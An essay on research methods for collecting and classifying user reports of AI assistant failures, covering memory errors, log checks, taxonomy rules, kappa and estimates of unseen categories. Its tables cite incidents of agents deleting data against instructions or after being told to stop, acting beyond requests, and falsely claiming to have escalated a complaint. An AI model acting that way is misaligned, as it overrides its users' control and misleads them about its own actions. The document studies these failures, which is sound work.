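Distinctive and important events are easier to recall, as the results on large household jobs suggest. Woolsey planned to accept only friendship incidents from the past year, but dropped the limit when pilot interviews showed that people recalled much older ones clearly and in detail. She added that recency matters more when people describe others or events less important to them. She had no recordings of the friendships to test whether her respondents' clear memories were accurate.

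After a serious failure of an AI assistant, users are likely to remember the harm much better than the conversation. The daughter in the invented medicine case had no reason to study the assistant's wording on Monday, because the schedule looked fine. By Thursday she had a frightening result to remember. She would then have told the story to her family, the doctor and perhaps a lawyer, and might have changed it each time.

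Categories based on remembered incidents will tend to group failures by the harm they caused. A researcher may end up with "medical harm" and "financial loss" because those are the parts people remember, although one misread number could cause either. The details that would distinguish a copying error from bad advice are the most likely to be missing or wrong. Minor failures will also be missing from the collection, including near misses that might have given warning of a serious failure.

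### Remedies and what they cost

*Response Effects in Surveys* (1974) treats omissions and telescoping as separate effects of time on memory, and covers aided recall, records and bounded recall as ways to deal with them. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one error can worsen the other. A list of example failures may help users remember an incident from last week, but it may also remind them of one from last year that they then misdate to last week.

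A short recall window reduces forgetting but requires many more respondents. If each user has a serious failure once every two years on average, a researcher who wants to collect 50 such incidents would need about 1,200 people when asking about the past 30 days, but 100 when asking about the past year. The census results suggest a compromise of asking about the past week or month for minor failures and the past year for serious ones.

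With the longer window, interviewers need to guard against telescoping. A second interview gives the firmest boundary but roughly doubles the interviewing, and some people will drop out between visits. It takes less work to anchor the window to a dated event by asking what has happened "since New Year's Day" or since the user started a new job, provided that the user knows the date. Scrolling through the dated titles of old conversations can also help, though they may prompt some memories and not others.

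Users can also mark an incident when it happens and describe it later, which interrupts them less than filling in a form. Capra (2002) tested a related method in which participants watched a video replay of their entire session and picked out and described the critical incidents. According to Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012), in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, this was about as effective as reporting incidents as they occurred. In an earlier thesis, *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification*, Capra noted that users supplied information an expert observer would have missed.

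Akers and colleagues had combined the two approaches in their SketchUp experiment, where participants clicked a button during the task and discussed clips afterwards. The researchers asked participants for a "play-by-play" of what they had been thinking and doing, and told them to say so if they could not remember. *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* reports that the researchers discarded only 4 of 353 episodes because the participant remembered too little. They discarded another 25 because the recording and commentary were unclear.

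This is encouraging, but the participants were describing events from the same session with a video in front of them, so we shouldn't expect similar results after six weeks without a recording. The discussion also takes time, and Akers and colleagues advise allowing about 20 minutes for every 15 minutes of tasks. A mark button would not have helped the daughter either, because she saw nothing to mark on Monday.

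One apparent advantage of delay is that users explain more. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, combined 29 studies that compared users who spoke their thoughts during a task with users who did so afterwards. Those who spoke afterwards gave more explanations, problem descriptions and design suggestions. They finished the tasks faster, but the whole session took longer. The additional explanations are not necessarily better, since people have had time to construct a reason. *Undo and Erase Events* cites an eye-tracking study that found strong correlations between where people had looked and what they later said. This is evidence that people remember what they attended to, but it is weaker evidence about why they acted.

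Interviewers who have no recording can use prompts from the cognitive interview, which Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues developed in 1984 for questioning witnesses. Its four main instructions adapt easily to an incident with an AI assistant:

- Return to the setting. "Where were you, what device were you using, and what did you need to finish?"
- Report everything, including details that seem unimportant.
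- Tell the story in another order, for example backwards from the moment you discovered the error.
- Describe it from another person's position, such as the pharmacist's.

The last prompt seems the least suitable here, because it can lead people to guess what somebody else saw. The others are worth using when an interviewer has time. A 1987 revision of the method increased the amount of correct information by 45 percent, and a later meta-analysis found almost the same accuracy as in standard interviews. At the same accuracy, a longer account contains more errors. A cognitive interview takes about an hour and needs a trained interviewer, so it suits a few dozen serious cases better than thousands of ordinary reports.

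Rereading the transcript is the most effective check on wording. It takes minutes for a short chat but may be impractical for a long one. At 250 words a minute, Allan Brooks would need nearly 67 hours to reread the million words he exchanged with ChatGPT. Rereading can also replace the original memory, so a researcher should record what the user remembers before showing them the transcript.

### What a log can and cannot verify

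Survey researchers use documents to supplement self-reports. Geisen, Lau and colleagues (2016), in *Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures*, note that records can improve data when people's recall is faulty. Similarly, a complete chat log lets a researcher check what the user and the assistant wrote, in what order and at what time, including whether a warning came before or after the user made a decision.

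A log alone does not establish whether the assistant's statements were true or what the user intended. Brooks's transcript shows that ChatGPT promised to escalate his complaint, but Adler needed OpenAI to confirm that ChatGPT had no way to do so. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to "make these numbers look better" might want a clearer chart or might want to hide a loss.

Beliefs are even harder to date. Published accounts differ on how long Brooks's delusion lasted. Timestamps show when each message was sent, but not when he began to believe what ChatGPT told him. To establish later harm, such as lost money or a damaged friendship, an investigator has to look outside the conversation.

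Logs may be missing for reasons related to the failure. Users may delete embarrassing conversations or use temporary chats for them. Similarly, in surveys of household spending, whether people had a record of a purchase depended partly on its date, frequency and cost. Accepting only reports with logs will improve accuracy but may exclude the most sensitive cases.

### A remembered account beside its log

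Suppose the daughter in the medicine case gives this account on 13 April 2026: "A fortnight ago I asked the assistant whether my mother's medicines were right. It told me to double her blood thinner and said it was certain. I had my doubts even then. She was on the double dose for a week. It makes things up to keep you happy, like that case in the paper."

The researcher writes this down, then compares it with the log. The last column gives the most likely error. This is a judgement, because the same mistake can have several causes.

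| Detail | Account | Log | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | A fortnight ago | Monday 2 March, six weeks before the interview | Telescoping |
| Request | To say whether the medicines were right | To turn the discharge letter into a schedule | Forgetting, with a plausible guess filling the gap |
| Action | Told her to double the dose | Listed two tablets a day, with no advice to change the dose | Hindsight |
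| Confidence | Said it was certain | Made no such claim, and asked her to check the schedule against the letter | Hindsight, and forgetting of the warning |
| Doubts | Had them at the time | She thanked the assistant and asked for larger type | Possibly hindsight |
| Duration | A week | On Thursday 5 March she wrote that the pharmacist had found the mistake | Exaggeration of a vivid event |
| Motive | To keep people happy | No evidence | Story from the news |

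The difference in what the assistant did matters most for the taxonomy. A coder who had only the account would file the case under bad medical advice, and a developer might then test whether the assistant recommends unsafe doses. The log shows a copying error, which developers should test for with photographed letters.

The daughter may have forgotten the warning, or she may have left it out because she did not follow it. *Healthcare managers’ experiences of technostress*, a critical incident study, lists both faulty memory and reluctance to look bad as limits on what its informants reported. An interviewer can ask whether she noticed the warning, but needs to avoid suggesting that the overdose was her fault.

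The researcher cannot confirm or dismiss her doubts from a polite message, since people often keep doubts to themselves, but could ask what she did with the schedule that evening. For the tablets, the log shows only when she told the assistant about the pharmacist, so the researcher has to get the number of extra tablets from the pharmacist or the packet.

The researcher should keep the original account unchanged and record corrections from the log beside it, because comparing the two helps estimate how often reports without logs are wrong. If 12 of 40 reports with logs misstate what the assistant did, the share among similar reports without logs is probably between 18 and 45 percent.

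## Sorting reports into categories and testing whether the categories hold

After checking reports against any available logs, researchers can sort them into categories. Flanagan left much of this stage to judgement, but later researchers have written down procedures that others can repeat and test. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent example for AI, sorting 695 incidents into 12 categories called failure modes. The incidents came from two public databases that summarise press reports, not from interviews with users. The same procedure can be applied to users' reports, but it might produce different categories.

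### Extracting the incidents

A report may contain several incidents or none. Allan Brooks's account contains at least two: ChatGPT encouraged a delusion for weeks, and it later claimed to have escalated his complaint. Coders need to separate the incidents before sorting because they are different failures and may need different tests.

In *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research* (2009), Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues accept an item as an incident only if the participant gives an example of it or explains why it mattered. If someone says only that supportive colleagues helped, the researcher goes back and asks for details. A second person then independently extracts incidents from a quarter of the transcripts, and the two compare their lists. Butterfield and colleagues drop any incident the two can't agree on. In a search for rare failures, it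 is safer to keep disputed incidents in a separate file, because people are more likely to disagree about an unfamiliar failure.

Wang and colleagues began with 950 database records and read the news reports linked to each one. They removed 135 that did not involve a real AI agent, 52 in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it. For each remaining incident, they filled in a sheet covering the setting, the type of agent, the people affected, the failure and the consequences.

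### Choosing one thing to classify

Every category in a taxonomy should describe the same kind of thing. Wang and colleagues classify what happened between the agent and the person, especially what the person could see, stop or undo. Five incidents in which an agent deleted data therefore each illustrate a different mode.

| Incident | Mode it illustrates |
|---|---|
| Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, and a folder of about 15 years of family photographs disappeared | Limited visibility |
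| Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing | Insufficient control |
| A Cursor coding agent deleted a firm's database and backups in about nine seconds | No timely intervention |
| An OpenClaw agent went on deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop | Intervention or handoff failure |
| Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition, and recovery largely failed | No effective repair |

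This division helps someone designing a stop button or an undo command, but a developer investigating why agents delete the wrong files would probably want all five together.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also used public databases, but sorted its 499 incidents twice, into 41 harms and 14 failure modes. Keeping two lists avoids confusing failure with harm, a problem in many taxonomies. However, users cannot see some kinds of failure. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey, also uses 14 failure modes, which include poor training data and the high cost of running AI systems. The daughter in the invented medicine case could not have observed either, so a taxonomy built from reports like hers should not rely on such categories.

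It is usually best to sort user reports by what the assistant did, because users can describe it and researchers can often confirm it from logs. Researchers can use separate columns for the harm, the suspected cause and the user's chances of stopping it.

### Grouping incidents and writing the rules

Seven documented failures, Brooks's complaint and six from Wang and colleagues, are enough to show how the sorting works.

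| What the assistant did | First group | Revised category |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a database that it had been told not to change | Deletions | Acted against an instruction |
| The OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop | Deletions | Acted against an instruction |
| Antigravity, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted a drive partition | Deletions | Did more than the user asked |
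| OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen for about $31 | Purchases | Did more than the user asked |
| ChatGPT told Brooks that it had escalated his complaint | Inventions | False claim about itself |
| ChatGPT supplied *Guardian* articles that the newspaper had never published | Inventions | Invented fact about the world |
| Cursor's support agent, signing itself "Sam", cited a company policy that did not exist | Inventions | Invented fact about the world, and possibly a false claim about itself |

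The first groups are easy to name but not very helpful. A "deletions" group includes both Replit's agent and Antigravity, although only Replit's user had explicitly forbidden changes. It leaves out Operator, which, like Antigravity, turned a small request into a larger action.

The revised categories need rules that a new coder could apply without having taken part in the discussion.

| Category | Include | Exclude |
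|---|---|---|
| Did more than the user asked | The assistant took an action outside the request | The user had forbidden the action or told the assistant to stop |
| Acted against an instruction | The user gave the instruction before the action or while it was under way | The user objected only afterwards |
| False claim about itself | The assistant gave a false account of what it is, can do or has done | The false statement concerned anything else |
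| Invented fact about the world | The assistant presented something as fact that no source supports | The assistant misread or miscopied a real source |

None of these rules depends on what the assistant "wanted". Wang and colleagues likewise based each mode on evidence in the source reports rather than presumed intentions. They also wrote criteria for telling similar modes apart. Coders need these criteria more than the definitions, since most disagreements are likely to concern cases near the boundary between two modes.

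### Incidents that fit two categories

The "Sam" incident is one of these hard cases. The agent invented a policy, and customers thought its answer was an official statement from a company representative. But a human name is not strictly a false statement. If coders think the name misled people as a false statement would, they should change the rule to cover anything the assistant "states or implies" about itself, then check whether the new wording brings in other reports.

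With that change, the incident belongs in two categories. Wang and colleagues labeled each incident with every mode the evidence supported. Their 695 incidents received 1,142 labels, about 1.6 each, so the percentages for the 12 modes add up to far more than 100.

Another option is to set an order of precedence. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) asked, in order, whether the assistant started listening when it should, captured the words correctly, understood them, and responded properly. They stopped at the first problem. When a user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and heard the temperature in Marietta, Georgia, the coders stopped at the second question and recorded a transcription error.

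A precedence rule assigns each incident to one category, which makes the totals simple. It works well when one error leads to another, as when an assistant mishears a question and then gives a wrong answer. The two problems with "Sam" have no such order, so the case would be missing from the count for whichever category ranked second. Allowing several labels is better for finding rare failures, because they may occur alongside common ones. But if nearly every report in one category also falls into another, the coders should consider merging the two.

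### Splitting, merging and recoding

Wang and colleagues first described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents. They assigned each description to one of three stages: during the interaction, after an error, or over a longer period. They then grouped similar descriptions within each stage.

They split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. "No timely intervention" covers problems that people could see but had no time to stop, while "intervention or handoff failure" covers failed attempts to stop the agent. They merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions. For example, incidents in which users could not tell what an agent had access to became part of "boundary violation".

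After each revision, two coders recoded the 200 incidents to check that the new definitions still worked. The definitions took more than sixteen rounds to settle. At two minutes per incident, sixteen rounds would take each coder about 107 hours. The work is tedious but necessary, because changing a rule to fit one report can change the category of others that seemed settled.

Butterfield and colleagues made similar changes in a study of 20 people who had coped well with change at work. They divided "support" into support from friends and family, from colleagues and from professionals, and combined several small groups into "self-care". They also considered whether at least 25 percent of participants had mentioned a category, a minimum they took from earlier research.

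That 25% minimum is unsuitable for finding rare failures. A category would need reports from five participants in a study of 20 people, but from 100 in a collection from 400, so a failure that nearly killed three of the 400 would be merged into a broader category. Coders should keep a distinct failure as a provisional category even if they have only one good report of it.

### Testing the categories on fresh reports

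Coders can adjust their rules until every report in front of them fits, so they should set some reports aside before they start. Butterfield and colleagues hold back the last 10 percent of interviews until the categories seem complete. They report that these interviews rarely require changes to the categories.

Wang and colleagues checked 280 database records that their original search had not selected. Of these, 23 qualified for the study, and all 23 fitted the existing modes. This is encouraging, but the records came from the same two databases, and broad categories can fit almost anything. Coders should therefore record how well each new report fits its category, not just whether it fits one.

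New reports can be used to test the four categories above. In one, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, denied knowing where a user was but could still name the closest McDonald's. This fits easily under "false claim about itself". Wang and colleagues placed it under "boundary violation" because they were classifying what the user understood about the assistant's access.

The invented medicine schedule fits none of the four categories. The assistant did the task it was given, and the rules for "invented fact about the world" exclude errors about a real source, such as the discharge letter. The coders need a fifth category for information altered in copying or summarising. They should then reread the earlier reports, because some may belong there too.

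### Cohen's kappa

The simplest test of whether rules are clear is to have two people apply them separately. The percentage of reports on which they agree can be misleading, because they will agree on many by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

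Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Each marks five as "false claim about itself", and three of those are the same reports.

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Coder A does not | 2 | 93 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 96 of 100 reports, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.96. By chance, both would mark a report 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58.

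Most of the 96 percent comes from reports that clearly don't belong in the category. If the coders had each marked five reports with no overlap, they would still have agreed on 90 percent, with a kappa slightly below zero. The same four disagreements would lower kappa much less for a common category. If each coder marked 50 reports and 48 of them were the same, agreement would again be 96 percent, but kappa would be 0.92.

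Kappa is also imprecise for rare categories. With only 100 reports, a rough 95 percent interval around a kappa of 0.58 runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Researchers can learn more by having both coders read every report that either coder or a keyword search has linked to the category, along with some similar reports that don't belong. Kappa from this set can't be compared with kappa from a random sample, but the disagreements will show which rule needs work.

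### Agreement on Wang and colleagues' 12 modes

After the definitions stopped changing, two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the collection. They then divided the other 556 between them.

| Mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People did not know that they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | Users could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 0.92 |
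| Limited visibility | Users could not see what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 0.85 |
| Insufficient control | Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated | 261 | 0.89 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 0.80 |
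| No timely intervention | People could see the problem but had no chance to stop it | 60 | 0.91 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or reach a human did not restore control | 42 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Those affected could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 0.79 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | Over time, the agent moved away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 0.74 |
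| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 0.89 |
| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users came to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed themselves | 54 | 0.81 |

These figures are high for categories that require so much judgement. The figure for behavioural drift may be the lowest because a gradual change is hard to establish from a short account. Coders would probably have the same trouble with user reports of an assistant that became more flattering over several months.

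Small differences in kappa between the rarer modes mean little. A mode with 42 incidents in the full collection would have about eight in a sample of 139. If each coder marked eight incidents, kappa would be 0.87 if they agreed on seven of them and 0.73 if they agreed on six.

The coders had also spent more than sixteen rounds discussing the definitions, so they may have shared an understanding that the written rules don't include. A stricter test would be to have someone who had not helped write the rules apply them.

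### The reliability record outside AI

The best-known test of the technique is *Studies in the Reliability and Validity of the Critical Incident Technique*, a 1964 job analysis by Andersson and Nilsson based on about 1,800 incidents. According to Woolsey, they found that the subcategories were stable and that changing the interviewer or the collection method only slightly affected the number and structure of the incidents. Other ways of studying the same job added no new information.

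This is good evidence that the technique can give consistent results. But a job has fairly settled duties, whereas people use an assistant for almost anything and developers change it every few months. Categories of assistant failures may therefore be less stable.

Andersson and Nilsson also suggested how much agreement to require when an independent judge sorts the incidents. Woolsey gives their standard as 75 to 85 percent for main categories and 60 to 70 percent for subcategories, while Butterfield and colleagues cite the same paper for a minimum of 80 percent. Neither version corrects for agreement expected by chance.

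Many researchers have not reported enough for readers to apply any standard. Gremler, in *The Critical Incident Technique in Service Research* (2004), reviewed 141 studies of services such as hotels, banks and airlines, of which 115 sorted incidents by content analysis. Of those 115:

- 44 studies (38 percent) gave no measure of reliability.
- 83 (72 percent) did not describe their sorting rules in detail.
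- 16 (14 percent) set aside a group of incidents to develop or check the categories.
- 45 gave the percentage of agreement between coders, which averaged 85 percent.
- 2 gave Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.745.

The 85 percent average is respectable, especially as Gremler used the lowest figure from each study. It would correspond to a kappa of about 0.81 with five equally common categories, but only 0.70 with two. Gremler also suspects that some researchers left out their figures because they were too low, which would make the published average too high.

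### Nine credibility checks

Butterfield and colleagues' enhanced critical incident technique includes nine checks, most of which would need some adjustment for reports about AI assistants. The last column below lists suggested adjustments.

| Check | Original procedure | Use with AI assistant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Tape interviews and work from the participant's words | Keep the original report and any conversation log |
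| Interview fidelity | An expert listens to every third or fourth interview for leading questions | Review the wording of written forms as well |
| Independent extraction | A second person extracts incidents from 25% of transcripts | Keep disputed incidents in a separate file |
| Exhaustiveness | Log new categories until no more appear | Keep a separate log for each kind of user |
| Participation rate | Work out what share of participants mentioned each category, with a minimum of 25% | Publish the share but drop the minimum |
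| Independent sorting | A judge sorts 25% of incidents, with a target of 80% agreement | Add every report in the rare categories |
| Participant check | Participants review their incidents and the categories | Ask reporters to correct facts and explain disagreements |
| Expert opinion | At least two experts consider whether the categories are useful, surprising or incomplete | Choose experts in the task, such as pharmacists for medicine errors |
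| Theoretical agreement | State the study's assumptions and compare the categories with published research | Compare them with existing AI taxonomies |

A category that matches nothing in the literature may still be sound. Butterfield and colleagues point out that it could be a discovery, which is the goal of a search for unknown failures.

None of the nine checks compares an account with an independent record of the event. That omission made sense in a study of how workers had experienced change, but it is a serious gap when the aim is to establish what an assistant did. In the medicine case, two careful coders working only from the daughter's account would agree perfectly on "bad medical advice" and miss the copying error.

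Stable categories can also be incomplete. Gremler describes a series of studies by Bitner and colleagues that began with 700 customers' accounts of good and bad service. The researchers identified three kinds of employee behaviour that affected satisfaction, and these held across a broad range of service industries. When they later asked employees instead of customers, they found a fourth kind, how staff deal with problem customers. Better agreement between coders could not have revealed this category, because customers had not reported such incidents. Similarly, reports from users alone may omit harm an agent did to people who never used it.

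### Categories built from users' own accounts

Baughan and colleagues' earlier study of voice assistants also tested a taxonomy on users' reports. They asked 107 regular users of products such as Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri to describe what they had said when the assistant failed, how it responded and what was happening around them. Removing unclear and repeated accounts left 199 failures from 12 sources. Misunderstood requests were the most common, with 38 reports, and cases in which the assistant cut the user off were among the rarest, with seven.

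These counts partly reflect the study's design. The researchers started from an existing taxonomy and asked each person about three of its 12 types, chosen at random. Each person could also describe one other failure of any kind. This method ensured that rare types received attention, but it gave people only one chance to describe a failure the taxonomy lacked.

Two coders sorted 101 of the reports and reached 70 percent agreement in their last session, after which one researcher coded the full set. If the coders used each of the 12 sources about as often as it appears in the final dataset, they would have agreed by chance only about 10 percent of the time, and kappa would be roughly 0.67. On that estimate, after correcting for chance, they agreed more than the two coders in the kappa example, who reached 96 percent agreement.

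Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided voice assistant failures quite differently in *Addressing Consumer Needs*, which studied how companies should respond to complaints. They used 5,894 consumer reviews and a set of interviews, and arrived at three broad types: poor handling of complex situations, poor personalisation, and doubts about the product's value. These types may help a company choose a remedy, but they are too broad for an engineer, since the third includes both privacy intrusions and a feeling that the assistant is not useful.

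Recent taxonomies of chatbot and agent failures mostly rely on posts, logs or databases instead of critical-incident interviews. Mittal and colleagues come closest to combining the approaches. They showed survey participants a name and a definition with each scenario, and anyone who had experienced that type of failure described the most recent occasion. Researchers can compare such descriptions with the definition to check whether users and coders understand a category the same way.

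### Should users classify their own reports?

Users have had trouble choosing categories for reports, although having them do it would save a great deal of work. In *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification*, software users struggled with an expert scheme because it required too much detailed diagnosis. Baughan and colleagues used simpler categories and asked about them in everyday language, but they still had to move some reports that users had filed under the wrong type.

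Users may also classify failures by who they think is to blame. In Baughan and colleagues' interviews, people tended to blame themselves when an assistant gave a reasonable answer to the wrong interpretation of an ambiguous question. If the categories included "user error", many would probably choose it, and the developer would not learn that the assistant should have asked what the user meant.

Butterfield and colleagues give participants a larger role, but only after the researchers have sorted the incidents. Participants check whether their own incidents fit the proposed categories. The researchers usually accept their changes, which is reasonable when a category describes what an experience meant to someone. With AI assistants, a user should have the final say on what they were trying to do, but not on whether the assistant misread a document or invented a fact. If the user and a coder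 disagree about such an error, the coder should recheck the evidence and record both views.

### Language models as coders

Language models can apply a finished set of rules to far more reports than people could read. They can also make the same mistake thousands of times, so researchers need to test the models on reports that people have already coded, excluding any used to write the models' instructions.

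Agreement between two models is not enough to show that they sorted the reports correctly. In Potts and Sudhof's study, two models agreed more closely when they read the same summaries than when they read the conversations. But a summary that leaves out the crucial detail will mislead both models in the same way. Models may also share a weakness with the assistant under study, such as accepting fluent but false statements.

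A model can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly on rare categories. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 reports describe a false promise to escalate a complaint, and a model finds 90 percent of them but wrongly marks 1 percent of the others. It will mark 18 reports correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only about 15 percent of the reports it marks will belong in the category, even though its overall accuracy will be about 99 percent.

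That model could be very useful, because a person would have to read only 118 reports to find 18 of the 20. Without that reading, it couldn't be used to count the category, because its total would be almost six times the true number.

The two missed reports are harder to find. Even if a person read a random sample of 300 of the 9,882 reports that the model left unmarked and found no false promises, as many as 1 percent of the unmarked reports, or about 99, could still contain one. To find misses more efficiently, coders can search for words such as "escalate" and "human review", lower the model's threshold for marking a report, or try a differently worded instruction. They should also have the model flag reports that fit no category and read those themselves, since a model told to choose from a fixed list may put a new kind of failure into an old category.

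## How many reports are enough to find the rare categories

Even well-tested categories can only cover failures that somebody reported. Collectors usually stop when more reports no longer produce new categories, which works for common failures but can easily miss rare ones. The number of categories that appear only once or twice gives a rough estimate of how much is missing, though no number of reports can prove that a taxonomy is complete.

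### Saturation and Flanagan's stopping rule

Saturation is the point at which further reports stop producing new categories. The sociologists Glaser and Strauss introduced the term in 1967 with a narrower meaning. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, they meant the point at which researchers find no more data to develop a category's properties. *Saturation in qualitative research* distinguishes four uses of the word, so researchers who claim saturation need to say what has stopped changing. For example, coders could read 200 reports without adding a category and still disagree about the boundary between two existing ones.

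Flanagan proposed a stopping rule in 1954. As Woolsey reports it, researchers count the new critical behaviours after the first 100 incidents and again at the estimated halfway point. They can stop when another 100 incidents add only two or three new behaviours. Flanagan expected this to take between 100 and 4,000 incidents, depending on how complex the material was. In the friendship study, Woolsey planned to interview 80 people but stopped at 70 because the answers had become repetitive.

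In Flanagan's rule, 100 incidents is only the first checkpoint, but some later researchers have reduced the rule to a minimum number. *Mothers’ strategies for creating positive breastfeeding experiences*, a Swedish critical incident study that identified 340 incidents, cites Flanagan for the view that saturation takes at least 100.

A newer method, by Guest, Namey and Chen, compares the number of new codes in each run of interviews with the number found in an initial set. Researchers commonly stop when the new codes amount to 5 percent or less of the initial number. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of aged care homes, used this method, and the number of new codes from family carers fell from 22 in the first interview to none by the fifth. The result depends heavily on the length of the run. If the initial set had 40 categories, two new ones would meet the threshold whether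 they came from the next three reports or the next 300.

### Why rare categories go missing

In Andersson and Nilsson's job analysis, 95 percent of the subcategories had appeared after two-thirds of the roughly 1,800 incidents. That sounds reassuring, but the percentage leaves out any subcategory that never appeared at all. A category that makes up 1 in 1,000 reports has about a 17 percent chance of being absent from 1,800:

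(1 − 0.001)^1,800 ≈ 0.17

The table gives the chance of missing a category entirely in collections of different sizes.

| Category's share of reports | 100 reports | 600 reports | 1,800 reports | 4,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 55% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 94% | 84% | 67% |

If there are several rare categories, the collection will probably miss at least one. With 20 categories that each make up 1 in 1,000 reports, a collection of 1,800 will miss about three on average and has less than a 3 percent chance of including them all.

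Flanagan's rule can also stop collection too early by chance. If one report in 20 still adds a new category, there is about a 26 percent chance that the next 100 reports will add three or fewer new categories.

Small interview studies also tend to miss rare categories. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* cites several studies that found 12 to 16 interviews adequate, but it also cites statistical work showing that small samples find only the most common themes. If one user in 100 could describe a failure, a set of 16 interviews would miss it 85 percent of the time.

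In *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, van Rijnsoever (2017) simulated 1,100 populations of 5,000 information sources each, such as people or documents, to see how many sources it takes to reach saturation, the point at which every code has been found. The rarity of the codes mattered more than their number. With 101 codes, each with on average less than a 10 percent chance of being found in a given source, random sampling generally needed more than 1,000 sources to find every code in 95 percent of trials. Choosing only sources that would add a new code reduced this to about 46.

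The figure of 46 understates the work that deliberate searching takes, because the simulation did not count the sources it discarded for adding nothing new. A real researcher has to spend time finding out which sources those are.

### Two estimates of what is missing

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes two years of butterfly trapping by the naturalist Corbet, who caught 118 species only once and 74 twice. When a collector catches so many species only once or twice, he has probably missed others that are about as rare.

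The Good-Turing estimate turns this idea into a probability. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) recounts. The chance that the next report will need a new category is roughly the number of categories seen once divided by the number of reports:

f₁ / n

Here f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one report, and n is the total number of reports. If we shuffle all the reports into a random order, the last one introduces a new category only if it is the only report in that category, and the chance of that is f₁/n. The next report to arrive should therefore have about the same chance of introducing a new category.

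If 600 reports fall into 40 categories, of which nine have one report each and six have two, the estimated chance that the next report will need a new category is 9/600, or 1.5 percent. That is about one new category in the next 67 reports. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only nine categories, and the true chance could plausibly be between almost zero and about 3 percent. Under Flanagan's rule, the researchers could probably stop here, since they can expect only one or two new categories from the next 100 reports.

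The calculation does not require knowing how common the categories are. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) derives it without assuming anything about their distribution. The estimate also gives a rough upper limit for new serious categories, since only some new categories will be serious. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) similarly uses it to put an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal an error when no earlier test has.

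Chao1 estimates the total number of categories, including those that nobody has reported yet:

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of categories found so far, and f₂ is the number with exactly two reports. In the example, the formula gives 40 + 81/12, or about 47, so at least seven categories are probably missing. If no category has exactly two reports, researchers can replace the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 to avoid dividing by zero.

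Chao1 gives a minimum because it is accurate only when the rare categories are about equally common. If some are much rarer than others, more categories will be missing than the formula predicts. For Corbet's butterflies, it estimates that at least 94 species went uncaught.

The two estimates measure different things. The 40 categories found cover about 98.5 percent of the reports that users are likely to send, but at most about 86 percent of all categories. A support team that wants to handle most complaints could reasonably stop at 600 reports. A researcher looking for rare and serious failures has less reason to stop there, because any of the seven missing categories could be that kind of failure.

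Researchers can also estimate how many new categories m further reports would bring:

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m]

Here f₀ is the estimated number of missing categories, 6.75 in the example. Another 600 reports would reveal about five of them, so doubling the number of reports would probably still leave some categories missing. *STADS* (2018), which gives a version of this formula for software testing, notes that statisticians normally advise against using it to predict beyond twice the original sample size.

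### How the estimates performed in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme applied these methods to a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many randomly altered inputs. Each different path that an input took through an image-processing program counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, including 447 that only one input had taken and 70 that exactly two had taken.

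Those counts give a Good-Turing estimate of about 7 in a million and a Chao1 total of about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, the Chao1 total had dropped to about 5,200. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was nearly 1,000 too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to estimate a lower bound, and the 24-hour estimate was at least 190 too low. The fuzzer changes its inputs based on earlier results, so it does not draw a steady random sample, which may explain the swing.

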